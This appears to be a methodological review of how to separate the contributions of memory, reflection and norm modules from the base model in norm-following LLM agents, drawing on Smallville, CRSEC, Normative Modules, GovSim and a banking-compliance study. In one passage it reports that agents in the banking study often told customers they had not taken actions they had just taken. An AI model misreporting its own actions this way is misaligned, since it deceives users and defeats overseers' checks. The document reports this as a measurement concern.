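# Separating the effects of memory modules, norm modules and the base model on norm-following in language-model agents

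## What it means to credit a module rather than the model

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, chooses what to do next, such as which message to send, what price to offer, or where to walk in a simulated café. The trained network on its own is the agent's base model. The builder puts a scaffold around it, which is all the code and prompts that determine what text the base model receives and what happens to the text it returns. Most scaffolds are divided into modules with one job each. A memory module keeps a record of earlier events. A reflection module has the base model comment on its own past conduct. A norm module infers, stores or applies the norms of the group the agent is in.

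Builders who add a memory or norm module often report that the agent cooperates more or breaks fewer rules. The module may have caused the gain, but the new agent usually differs from the old one in other ways too: its prompts contain more hints, it calls the base model more often, and its designer has had time to tune it to the test. The base model may also have been so weak that almost any help would have raised the score, in which case the same module will do little for a stronger model. Anyone who wants to use the module with next year's model or a different group of partners needs to know what caused the gain, but studies seldom establish this. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which varied base model and scaffold independently on a fixed set of tasks, says that the question of how much each contributes to a gain is "rarely answered directly".

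Du (2026) argues in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that having or lacking memory often makes more difference than the choice of base model. Du's examples show that memory can matter a great deal. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that depend on one another across sessions, agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while agents with only a long context completed roughly 45%. But each example switches a module on or off, and none reports the effect of changing the base model, so they cannot show that memory matters more than the base model.

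### The parts of an agent

A formula from the Concordia Contest, a competition for cooperative agents at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, makes the division explicit. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, write an agent's policy as

π ≡ LLM(f(o))

where o is the observation, the text that reaches the agent from its surroundings; f is the scaffold, which turns that observation into a prompt; and LLM is the base model, which turns the prompt into a probability distribution over replies. The policy π is the behaviour of the whole. The scaffold can hold much more than clever wording: Smith and colleagues mention persistent memory, numerical computation, logical constraints and the preprocessing of complex observations. Contestants submitted only f, and the organisers supplied one base model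 for everybody.

Most agents are more complicated than the formula, because many scaffolds also rewrite or block the base model's output, and many call the base model to do their own work. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a critical review of language models in social simulation, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) describe memory, reflection, planning and communication modules that often consist of chained or nested prompts, with retrieval systems and coordinating code around them. Such a module depends on the base model for most of its ability. If a memory module has the base model summarise the day's events, for example, the memory will be poor when the base model summarises badly. "The effect of the module" can therefore only mean the difference between a complete agent with the module and a complete agent without it, and there is no reason to expect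 that difference to be the same for every base model.

Memory shows how closely the two intertwine. Du describes it as a loop of writing, managing and reading. At step t the agent reads from its store M_t whatever bears on the current input x_t and chooses an action a_t. The module then updates the store:

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

Here o_t is feedback from the environment and r_t is any reward. A well-designed update U summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. The agent's actions determine what enters the store, and the store shapes the next action, so one bad write can spoil many later steps. Two agents with identical memory code but different base models will therefore soon hold different memories.

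### Norms and sanctions

*SCENE* (2026), a benchmark that places an agent in a simulated group chat, gives an everyday example of a norm. A group of college friends may prefer to joke when one of them shares bad news. A newcomer who responds with open sympathy comes across as awkward, and the others turn the remark into a joke, ignore it or gossip about it. Nobody states the rule, so the newcomer has to work it out from what the others do and how they react to mistakes.

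Measurement requires a tighter definition. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. A sanction is the group's response to a violation, such as a reprimand, a fine or exclusion. Physical constraints such as walls are not norms, because an agent cannot violate them. In the paper's notation, w is 1 when the norm permits a move and 0 when it does not, and the sanction signal is 1 − w. Norm adherence is the share of applicable occasions on which an agent follows the norm. An agent that follows it on 40 of 50 such occasions has an adherence of 80%.

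Real sanctions carry less information than that signal. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading the Room* that human groups usually enforce their norms through silence, avoidance and exclusion, none of which identifies the offence. They built norm modules for this situation. The agent drafts a message, and the module edits it to fit the norm it has inferred from the group's past conversations.

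### Where the agent acts, and with whom

An agent that follows norms in one setting may not follow them in another, so an experimenter also has to report the test environment and the other agents in it. Smith and colleagues call the rules and dynamics of a simulated environment, without the agents, the substrate. In one of their substrates, fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds. The other agents are the co-players, or background population. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular set of co-players, so replacing stubborn merchants with generous ones creates a new scenario on the same substrate.

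In resident mode, copies of the evaluated agent form the majority and the co-players a minority. This tests whether the copies keep cooperating with each other, including when the minority does not cooperate. In visitor mode, the evaluated agent is in the minority and must follow conventions it did not set. A norm module can contribute more in visitor mode, because residents largely set the conventions themselves, and an agent can look perfectly adapted to a group made up mostly of its own copies.

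A test is held-out when the designers do not see its scenarios until the final evaluation. The contest had a development phase with public scenarios and feedback, then an evaluation phase with scenarios the contestants had not seen. This split copies the one between training and test data in machine learning, because designers who can see a test will build for it, knowingly or not.

### Dividing the credit: an invented example

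Suppose that a builder tests one norm module on two base models and measures norm adherence in all four combinations. The figures are invented.

| Base model | Without the module | With the module | Effect of the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Strong | 60% | 65% | +5 points |

The usual way to estimate a module's effect is an ablation: remove or disable the module, keep the rest fixed and measure the change. On the weak model the ablation gives 30 points, on the strong model 5. Both results are correct, and a paper that used only one of the models would report only one of them. The difference between them is the interaction effect:

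(65 − 60) − (50 − 20) = −25 points

If the interaction were zero, the module would raise adherence by the same amount on both models, and that amount would be its credit. With an interaction of minus 25 points, there is no single correct figure for the module's credit, even when all four adherence rates are known, because the credit depends on whether the module or the model is changed first. Adherence rises by 45 points in total, from 20% for the weak model without the module to 65% for the strong model with it. A builder who adds the module first sees a rise of 30 points from the module, then 15 from changing the model. A builder who changes the model first sees a rise of 40 points from that change, then 5 from the module.

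One way out is to average over the orders:

- module: ½ × (30 + 5) = 17.5 points
- base model: ½ × (40 + 15) = 27.5 points

The two shares add up to 45. They are Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a team's earnings. Each member receives its marginal contribution, averaged over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. The rule splits the interaction equally, so the module gets its 30 points on the weak model minus half of the 25-point interaction. This division is fair, but the module's share does not match its gain on either model. Someone who already has the strong model should expect the module to add 5 points. The share also depends on which base models are compared, so adding a third would change it. For most purposes, the four raw figures are more useful than any division of credit computed from them.

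The strong model already follows the norm 60% of the time, so it has less room to improve. But the module also removes a smaller share of its failures, 5 of 40 (12.5%) compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) on the weak model. Limited room to improve therefore does not fully explain the interaction in this example, though it may in others. When a model already follows the norm almost every time, removing the module makes almost no measurable difference, however capable the module is. In a pilot for *The Harness Is the Model*, an experiment on compliance with banking rules, every scaffold handled between 97.3% and 100% of cases correctly, and Huyut (2026) then made the tasks harder before the main run.

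The other difficulty is random variation. With 100 episodes in each cell of the invented table, the standard error of the module's effect on the strong model is about 7 points, so a gain of 5 could easily be noise. The interaction is estimated from all four cells, which raises its standard error to about 9 points. Detecting an interaction therefore takes more data than detecting a simple effect of the same size, but experimenters often choose their sample size for the simple effect.

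### What happens with real components

Huyut's main run shows how hard it is to establish an interaction between model and scaffold. Huyut tested four open-weight models in each of five scaffolds (the paper calls them harnesses) on 156 cases in a simulated retail bank. The share of cases handled correctly ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% across scaffolds for qwen3.8-flash-next, but varied by only 1.9 points for deepseek-v4.1-flash. The formal test for an interaction over all 3,120 episodes gave p = 0.07, which Huyut treats as only suggestive. Finding a clear scaffold effect on one model and no detectable effect on another does not establish that the two effects differ.

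A component can even help one model and hurt another. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, switched five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) on and off in all 32 combinations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several documents, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version from 0.369 to 0.441. The loss held up over ten random seeds, but the gain comes from a single run, and the two models differ in more than size. Neither task in the experiment involved norms. Still, a builder who tested reflection on only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

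Liu measured all 32 combinations of components for the smaller model and could therefore compute exact Shapley values. Memory's value was slightly negative on HotpotQA (−0.016, not distinguishable from zero) and slightly positive on school mathematics (+0.015). Reflection's value was near zero on HotpotQA and +0.065 on mathematics. The HotpotQA value is an average across combinations, and reflection lowered performance there when tool use was the only other component. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divided credit among planning, reasoning, action and reflection in the same way and also found a low share for reflection. Both results are specific to the tasks and models tested, so neither establishes a general value for reflection.

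The evidence is mixed on whether modules matter less as base models improve, as they do in the invented table. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on a benchmark for general assistants, registered this hypothesis before testing it. Liu's results give it some support: the advantage of the best subset of components over the full set shrank from 32% on the small Llama model to about nothing on Claude Haiku 4.5. Other results count against it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard of software-repair tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, tested two scaffold parts, labelled "skills" and "meta", in all combinations. Their effects on task success were 22 and 26 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 47 and 54 points with the more capable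 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On the Pro model, however, the two parts could largely substitute for each other. Either one alone raised success from near zero to between 55% and 60%, adding the other then helped little, and the interaction between them was minus 51 points. Removing either part from the complete agent would therefore have made little difference. Someone who saw only those two ablations could conclude that neither part mattered, even though nearly all of the agent's success depended on having at least one of them.

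### Rival explanations of a gain

Crossing modules with base models shows how far a gain depends on the model, but not which aspect of the module produced it. There are at least four possible explanations besides the one the builder has in mind, and each needs its own control.

The module's prompts may contain information that the agent without it never receives. Wynn and colleagues, for example, print the prompts for their norm modules. One tells the base model that some agents know and follow a criterion and will give unhelpful responses to anyone who does not. Another adds that the hidden norm may involve constraints on wording, required symbols, formatting or the placement of certain elements, and the hidden norms in the experiment are of just these kinds. The comparison agent, which has only a memory of past discussions, gets no such hint; its instructions only tell it to re-establish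 dialogue if others will not engage. A difference between the two agents could therefore come from the module's inference process or from a few sentences that could be added to any prompt. A prompt-only control distinguishes these explanations by giving an agent without the module the same information and hints in plain text. If this agent does as well as the one with the module, the improvement should be credited to the hints.

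Wording and length can also matter apart from content. Liu repeated the main comparison with paraphrased templates and with prompts of matched length, and the pattern held in both cases. But in Huyut's bank, adding eighty harmless entries of customer history that had no bearing on the rules raised the rate of violations from 9.6% to 11.1%. A memory module therefore adds at least two things, useful records and extra length, which can have opposite effects.

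A module's apparent effect may also come from extra computation. A module that drafts, criticises and rewrites calls a model several times where the plain agent calls it once, and some modules call a stronger model than the agent's own. The newcomer agent of Wynn and colleagues runs on Gemma-3 4B, a small model, while its norm module may use a larger one to infer the norm and edit the newcomer's messages. The memory-only agent makes no separate call for either purpose. Wynn and colleagues also ran the memory-only agent on stronger models, which controls for model strength but not for the number of calls. A matched-call control accounts for both by letting an agent without the module make as many calls to the same models and use them in some ordinary way, such as a general request to reconsider the draft.

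In Huyut's reviewer scaffold, a second copy of the same model sees the rules and the conversation so far, then approves or blocks each action that changes an account and each message to the customer. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4%. Since the reviewer is the same model, the improvement cannot come from a stronger one. It might come from the act of review or from a second look of any kind. The scaffold also used about 1.8 times as many input tokens as the plain loop, and it is an open question whether an agent with the same token allowance and no reviewer would have caught as many errors.

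Gains from fitting a module to familiar test conditions disappear elsewhere. A designer who watches an agent fail against a particular stubborn co-player, adjusts the module and tries again is fitting the module to that co-player. Several entrants to the Concordia Contest reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation, which is what such fitting would produce. Held-out tests help detect it, but a lower score on them isn't enough to show that the module's gains have disappeared, because the new scenarios may be harder. The builder has to run the agent with and without the module on both the development and held-out scenarios. If adherence drops from 65% to 50% with the module and from 60% to 45% without it, the module still adds 5 percentage points on the held-out scenarios.

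Held-out scenarios don't control for what the base model learned in training. A model trained on many descriptions of queueing can stand in line without a module. Both Li and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues address this by using arbitrary norms, called silly rules in the literature, that the base model is unlikely to have met. One of the debate norms requires agents to write "drendal" in place of "and", so an agent that complies must have learned the rule during the experiment. However, success with invented rules may be weak evidence of how agents behave under familiar ones, where training accounts for much of the behaviour.

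Finally, an agent can satisfy the checker without having identified the norm. Suppose every message in a community must contain a smiley, and the scoring program looks for one. An agent that copies everything its co-players do will score perfectly without working out what the group enforces, and it will go wrong as soon as copying puts it at a disadvantage or the co-players disagree. The control is a decoy behaviour, something the co-players do that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues gave individual co-players such habits, such as writing in lower case, and found that their agents often copied these along with the norm, an error known as over-imitation. Li and colleagues gave one unsanctioned habit to all the co-players at once, so an agent could not dismiss it as one individual's quirk and could distinguish it from the norm only by the sanctions.

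A module's measured effect also depends on what the checker reads. Huyut scored each episode from both the log of executed actions and the messages. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26% of violations the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken. A checker that read only the conversation would have recorded those violations as correct refusals. A module that taught the agent to phrase refusals well could therefore raise such a checker's score without reducing violations.

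No single control separates the effects of the hints, the extra calls and the rest of the module. A prompt-only agent may still make fewer calls than the agent with the module, and a matched-call agent may lack the hints. A builder therefore needs a series of agents, for example the plain agent, one with the hints, one with the hints and the extra calls, and one with the full module. The credit each addition receives then depends on the order in which the builder adds them, for the same reason as in the two-by-two table.

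### Cooperation scores and norm adherence

Cooperation and norm-following are different outcomes, though papers on these agents tend to treat them as the same. A module can raise one while lowering the other. The contest's score describes a population, since it is the proportion of agents in a scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies. In visitor mode, most of those agents are co-players, so a module that made the evaluated agent more persuasive could raise the score by changing what the co-players do. Norm adherence is how well the evaluated agent itself follows a rule that its group enforces or expects.

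The rule need not benefit anyone. Wynn and colleagues cite theoretical work in which group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule, and dress codes and greeting rituals are common in human societies though they have no direct effect on the group's welfare. Some norms may even work against cooperation. In one of the contest's substrates, workers can win higher wages if enough of them strike. If the co-players shunned anyone who went on strike, a visiting agent with an excellent norm module would stay at work, and it would get full marks for adherence and none for cooperation.

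In Wynn and colleagues' debate community, co-players share their reasoning only with a newcomer that follows the norm, so better adherence leads to more correct answers. The experimenters wrote this sharing rule, and the benefit would disappear without it.

An agent can also achieve high adherence by doing very little. A bank assistant that refuses every request executes no forbidden transactions, so Huyut counts over-refusals, where the agent fails to take a required action, separately from violations. Li and colleagues report whether the agent finished its task, whether it did so without a violation, and how the other members of the community fared. Separate figures let a reader distinguish a module that helps the agent act within the norms from one that prevents violations by making the agent do less.

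## Early agent architectures with memory, reflection and norm components, 2023–2024

In 2023, a language model could play a character convincingly for one exchange, but its prompt could not hold the record of a character's whole life. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a scaffold that records an agent's experiences, retrieves the relevant ones at each moment, draws conclusions from them and plans ahead. They used it to run 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated village inspired by the video game The Sims. Two projects from 2024 built norm modules for agents of this kind. All three teams used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, so their scores are now of historical interest. The designs have lasted longer, and Du describes Park and colleagues' way of ranking memories as still influential in later systems.

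### Memory, reflection and planning in Smallville

The core of the scaffold is the memory stream, a list of short sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". Each record carries the time of its creation and the time of its last retrieval. Before the agent acts, the scaffold scores every record:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the record was last retrieved. The base model rates each event's importance from 1 to 10 when it enters the stream, giving cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out an 8. The scaffold computes relevance, the similarity in meaning between the record and the current situation, from numerical representations of the two texts. It then rescales each of the three terms to between 0 and 1, adds them with equal weight, and puts as many of the highest-scoring records into the prompt as will fit.

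Suppose a student is discussing a chemistry test. This morning's breakfast might score 0.9 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, for a total of 1.1. A teacher's advice from yesterday might score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 1.8, and would enter the prompt first. The importance rating and the numerical representations come from a language model, so retrieval also depends on the base model.

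Reflection adds more abstract records to the same memory stream. It starts when the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The base model reads the latest 100 records and proposes three questions about them. The scaffold retrieves records relevant to each question, and the base model writes several insights, citing the records that support them. Park and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a student called Klaus, who has to choose one person to spend an hour with. He picks Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passes but hardly knows, when the stream contains only observations. When reflection is added, he picks Maria because the stream now includes the conclusion that they both care about research.

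Planning keeps behaviour consistent over a day. The base model drafts a plan for the day in five to eight items, then breaks these down into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The agent also stores the plan in its memory stream and revises it when something unexpected happens. Without a plan, the model chooses Klaus's actions from moment to moment and has him eat lunch at 12:00 and again at 12:30 and 1:00.

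### The ablation and its scores

Park and colleagues tested these components by running the full architecture for two game days and then interviewing the agents about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to sudden events and their views of other people. Each agent answered every question four times, once with its whole memory stream and three times with parts of the stream blocked. For a human baseline, crowdworkers watched the same two days and wrote answers in the agent's voice. Each of 100 evaluators then watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked the five answers to each of five questions by believability. The team converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games similar to chess ratings.

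| Condition | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agent with no memory stream. Park and colleagues reported that the full agent scored about eight standard deviations above the agent with no memory stream. This standard deviation measures TrueSkill's uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more people vote, so the figure makes the gap sound larger than it is. Win rates are easier to interpret. With TrueSkill's usual settings, the full agent's 3-point lead over the agent without reflection means it wins about 70% of direct comparisons, and its 8.7-point lead over the agent with no memory stream means it wins about 93%.

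Reading the table from the bottom up, observations add 4.4 points, planning adds 1.2 and reflection adds 3.0. These gains hold only for this order of removal. No agent had reflection without planning, so the results don't show whether planning would add more or less to an agent that already reflected. The ablation also didn't test the retrieval formula, so an agent that simply read its most recent records might have scored as well as one that used all three terms of the formula. Du recommends that ablations isolate what an agent writes to memory, how it retrieves records and how it compresses them.

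In the interviews, the ablated agents answered questions about two days that had been simulated with the full architecture, including conversations and plans that reflection had helped to shape. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare, and they expect it to understate the true differences. That is plausible, since even the weakest agent was asked about a coherent history. But some questions, such as who is running for mayor, can be answered only from the memory stream, so the test design accounts for part of the advantage of having one.

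Park and colleagues used the same base model, gpt-3.5-turbo, in every condition, so it cannot explain the differences between conditions. Because they tested only one model, the experiment cannot detect an interaction between model and architecture. They expected the same architecture to remain useful as models improved, and they listed a comparison of models as future work. They had no prompt-only control. The closest equivalent is an example outside the rated experiment, in which the prompt contained a summary of all the experiences of Isabella, an agent who works at the village café. When asked what she was passionate about, the agent gave a vague answer, but it gave a specific one when the scaffold retrieved selected memories instead. They also did not match the number of model calls across conditions. Each reflection required several earlier calls to the base model, and agents without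 access to reflections were given no extra computation to compensate.

The evaluators judged believability, not norm adherence, and an agent could give consistent, believable interview answers while breaking the village's rules. Taillandier and colleagues warn that believable dialogue does not show that a simulation reproduces how people make decisions. Even for exploratory work, they would accept such simulations only if the patterns hold across new random seeds, paraphrased prompts and a change of model.

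Even with the full set of memory, reflection and planning modules, some agents broke rules during the two-day Smallville run. Several walked into a bathroom that another agent was using, and a few entered shops after closing time. Park and colleagues suggest changing the prompt to describe the room as a "one-person bathroom". They also suspected that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had made the agents too cooperative. Isabella, who was organising a Valentine's Day party, rarely turned down a suggestion for it, even a Shakespeare reading that had nothing to do with her interests. A count of cooperative acts in Smallville would therefore have included the effects of the base model's training as well as those of the scaffold.

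The party is the project's best-known result. Word of it spread from Isabella to 12 other agents, and five of them came. Park and colleagues did not rerun the simulation without reflection or planning, so the party cannot be attributed to either component.

### The report of a collapse within 48 hours

Du's survey misdescribes the reflection ablation. It says that removing reflection made the agents decline from coherent multi-day planning to repetitive, context-free responses within 48 simulated hours. Park and colleagues never simulated agents without reflection because, they say, the simulations would have diverged. They tested that condition in interviews, where it ranked second out of five, ahead of the human crowdworkers. The 48 hours may come from the two game days before the interviews, and the repetition from Klaus's three lunches, though that example illustrates the lack of a plan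 rather than the lack of reflection. Du also credits the architecture with "months of coherent social behavior", but the original simulation covered two days.

In the same passage, Du also writes that Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and stores working programs in a skill library, reached milestones 15.3 times more slowly without the library. But elsewhere in the survey, Du gives 15.3 as the factor by which Voyager outpaced earlier Minecraft agents. Those agents differed from Voyager in more than the library, so the comparison provides little evidence about the library's own effect.

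Du gives three examples for the claim that memory often matters more than the choice of base model. Both figures are among them, so only the MemoryArena comparison remains.

### Four norm modules in a café

In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) used Smallville to test whether a group of agents could develop its own norms. They placed ten agents with conflicting tastes in the village café. Some liked to smoke, talk loudly or leave tips, and others objected. Three were norm entrepreneurs, agents that begin with norms and try to persuade others to adopt them. Their architecture, CRSEC, is named after its four modules: creation and representation, spreading, evaluation, and compliance.

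In the creation module, the base model writes five norms for each entrepreneur, based on the entrepreneur's character description. The module stores each norm as a sentence with an importance score from 1 to 100, a type, and two switches that show whether it is active and whether it is valid. The type is "descriptive" for what people usually do and "injunctive" for what they ought to do.

Norms begin to spread when an agent sees behaviour that conflicts with its own norms. Norm entrepreneurs always start a conversation about the conflict, while ordinary agents decide whether to do so based on their character. The listener then uses its base model to check whether what the speaker said contains a norm. Agents can also extract norms from their own thoughts about what they have observed.

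The evaluation module accepts a candidate norm only if it fits the conversation or thought it came from, is new to the agent, has the right type and does not contradict any norm the agent already holds. When the importance scores of an agent's norms total more than 350, the base model merges related norms into broader ones. The compliance module inserts the accepted norms into the prompts for daily plans and individual actions.

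Ren and colleagues follow one smoker, Carlos, through this process. At 9:00 on the first day, a pregnant customer tells him about the harm of smoking indoors, and he apologises and puts out his cigarette. Twelve minutes later he lights another, and an entrepreneur tells him that smoking in the café is forbidden. By 9:17 the norm is in his database. On the second day he takes the norm into account when planning and reminds another smoker of it. His relapse after the first conversation suggests that storing the norm helped. However, an ordinary memory stream would also have recorded both conversations, and nobody tested Carlos with only a memory stream.

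The team ran the simulation five times for two game days each. They measured the number of social conflicts, the share of agents that had accepted a norm into their databases and the share that followed it in their plans and actions. By the end of the second day, every agent in every run had accepted and followed the norms against indoor smoking and noise. The tipping norm took longer but also became established in every run, and conflicts almost disappeared. More than 70% of the agents had accepted all three norms within a quarter of a day, but it took nearly three quarters of a day for the same share to act on them, and longer for tipping.

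Ren and colleagues removed no component and ran no group without the four modules. They could not have measured norm acceptance in such a group, since an agent without a norm database cannot accept a norm into it, but they could have measured adherence in plans and actions. The obvious comparison was with Park and colleagues' agents in the same café. Some of those agents would have followed the rules without the modules. According to the character descriptions, seven of the ten agents already opposed smoking or considered it harmful, so full adherence required three smokers to change their behaviour. For noise, five agents needed to change.

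A more serious difficulty is that the prompts already contained two of the three norms that emerged in every run. The prompt for creating norms uses a ban on smoking indoors, with the maximum importance of 100, as its worked example, and the prompt for actions includes "No smoking indoors" as a sample norm. The prompt for daily plans gives having lunch and tipping afterwards as a sample entry.

The ten agents were evenly divided on tipping at the outset, and two of the three norm entrepreneurs favoured it. Ren and colleagues conclude that the entrepreneurs' efforts led the group to adopt it. But every agent's planning prompt contained the same example of a tip after lunch, which would also push all five runs towards tipping. A run without the example, or with entrepreneurs who opposed tipping, would have separated the two explanations. A norm of maintaining a healthy environment also spread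 in all five runs, though no character description or initial norm mentioned it. This is better evidence that the agents can arrive at norms nobody wrote down for them, although a model trained on human text would easily produce this one.

The human evaluation measured whether each module produced sensible output, but not whether there would have been more smoking in the café without that module. Thirty people each followed one agent through its two days and rated how far they agreed with samples of each module's output. The average rating was 5.63 on a scale of 1 to 7. Norm creation scored highest, at 6.44, largely because the norms matched the entrepreneurs' descriptions. Extracting norms from observations and the four checks scored lowest, just above 5, partly because the base model rated nearly every norm between 80 and 100.

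Ren and colleagues used both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but did not compare them, and included no prompt-only or matched-call control. Expense may be part of the reason. Each run took about a week and cost more than $500, and the earlier Smallville simulation had cost thousands of dollars.

### Learning which chieftain to obey

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, did compare an agent that had a norm module with one that did not. Their starting point is a problem from game theory. In a cooperation dilemma, a player i can gain by departing from the strategies that are best for the group as a whole. If u_i is the player's payoff and v_i is the cost of the sanctions that others impose, the player's payoff after sanctions is

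u′_i = u_i − v_i

If cheating has a payoff of 5 and cooperating has a payoff of 3, any penalty for cheating greater than 2 makes cooperation the better choice. But the players have to agree on what to punish, and many different agreements would be stable once in place. Human groups often decide this through what Sarkar and colleagues call a classification institution, a public authority such as a chief or a court that declares which acts are punishable. A newcomer then has to learn which of several would-be authorities the group follows.

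The base model proposes possible actions. For each one, the module prompts it to judge whether the community would criticise the action and whether a given institution would. An institution gains influence over the agent's choices when its verdicts agree with the community's. The module adjusts this influence with the Weighted Majority algorithm, a standard method for learning which of several advisers to trust. A common version halves an adviser's weight each time the adviser is wrong. If two institutions, such as two chieftains, start with equal weight and one is wrong three times, its weight falls to an eighth of the original and the other holds 89% of the total. The agent then chooses the action least likely to draw sanctions according to the institution it trusts. The module calculates the weights by ordinary arithmetic, so this calculation depends on the base model only for the judgements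 used as input.

The test took place in Skymeadow, a simulated farming village with up to five crops. Chieftains announce which fruit to harvest, and the villagers criticise anyone who picks the wrong one. The co-players follow fixed rules, and the evaluated agent arrives as a lone newcomer instructed to be a good citizen. This makes the agent's own behaviour easier to isolate than in the café, where all ten agents ran the new architecture and influenced one another.

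The first experiment had one chieftain, whom all the villagers ignored. With five villagers, the agent with the module almost stopped picking the chieftain's apples. The agent without it kept picking many of them, even though its neighbours picked something else and criticised it for not doing the same. With only one villager, the agent with the module did worse and often obeyed the chieftain. Sarkar and colleagues call this an error in one place and reasonable in another, where they argue that a single neighbour is hardly a community. The second experiment had several chieftains, and the villagers obeyed one of them. The agent with the module followed that chieftain in at least 90% of its harvests in every setting, while the other agent often failed to, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it. Each result comes from three repetitions.

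The comparison shows that the module as a whole improved norm adherence in this village, but it is less clear that the agent learned whom to obey. If the right chieftain keeps asking for apples, as in the transcripts Sarkar and colleagues print, a newcomer can score perfectly by picking whatever its neighbours picked last time. Distinguishing obedience from copying would require the chieftain to switch to plums without warning. An agent that had identified the authority would switch at once, while one that copied its neighbours would be a step behind.

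The sanctions were also explicit. In one example, a villager scolds the newcomer for disobeying "Chieftain Ophilia's guidance", which names the authority. Wynn and colleagues tested norm modules in 2026 without such explicit cues. Given this criticism, the plain agent's failure is surprising. A likely explanation is that its instructions, unlike the module's questions, did not tell it to take criticism into account. Sarkar and colleagues do not describe a control that added a sentence to the plain agent's prompt telling it to consider whether the villagers or the chieftain would criticise each action. They also do not describe one that matched the extra calls the module makes for each possible action. GPT-4 is the only model they name, so the experiment does not show how much the module would add to another model.

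They also claim that the module increases group welfare, but they measured conformity, not welfare. The agents were told that the village does better when everyone harvests the same crop, but the simulation contains no such benefit, and the authors acknowledge that they did not examine payoffs in depth. In one transcript, the newcomer and its neighbours reject the call for apples, saying the elders taught them to value diversity, but nearly all of them then pick bananas hour after hour.

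## A shared-resource simulation: changing the model, the prompt and the communication

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which each agent's income depends on what the others do, unlike in Skymeadow. Five agents share a renewable resource, and if they take too much, it disappears and nobody earns anything more. In the three versions of the simulation, the agents are fishermen on a lake, shepherds on a public pasture, or factory owners who pollute a river. The team ran the same scaffold on a range of base models, then tried two changes: adding a sentence to the agents' memories and removing their discussions. The scores are out of date because they come from models of 2024 or earlier, but the experiment is still useful because it measures the effects of the model and of an added sentence within the same scaffold.

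### One month at the lake

The scaffold is a simplified version of the Smallville architecture, with memory and reflection but without the detailed daily plans. All five agents in a group use the same base model. A month in the fishery has five steps:

1. Each agent receives the rules, its key memories and the question of how many tons of fish to catch. The agents answer privately, and the simulation carries out all the catches at once. If they ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish at random until none are left.
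2. A character called the mayor announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
3. Each agent's base model writes down anything from the chat that it needs for planning, such as an agreement to catch at most 10 tons each. The note goes into the agent's memory.
4. The base model reflects on the stored records, much as in Smallville.
5. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons.

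If h_t is the stock at the start of month t and H_t is the total catch, the next month starts with

h_{t+1} = min(100, 2 × (h_t − H_t))

The stock does not shrink if the group takes no more than half of it, which in a full lake means 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Suppose each agent takes 12. The first month's catch of 60 leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents ask for 60 tons, get 40, and the lake is empty. Each has caught 32 tons on average, whereas at 10 tons a month each would have caught 120 over the year.

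Survival time is the number of months, up to 12, that the stock stays above the collapse point of 5 tons. Survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months. Over-usage is the percentage of individual harvests that exceed the sustainable level, so a catch of 11 tons from a full lake counts the same as a catch of 90.

These measures capture cooperation rather than norm adherence. Groups often agree on a limit in the chat, but over-usage compares each catch with the sustainable level instead. GPT-4-turbo agents tended to propose limits below the sustainable level, so an agent could have exceeded its group's limit without adding to the over-usage score.

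### Most models emptied the lake in the first month

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version. Only five models ever kept a resource going for a full year.

| Base model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Runs survived, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

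The other eleven models, among them GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, failed in all 165 of their runs, and most of their groups exhausted the resource in the first month. Every model used the same scaffold, so whether a group had any chance of surviving depended on the base model.

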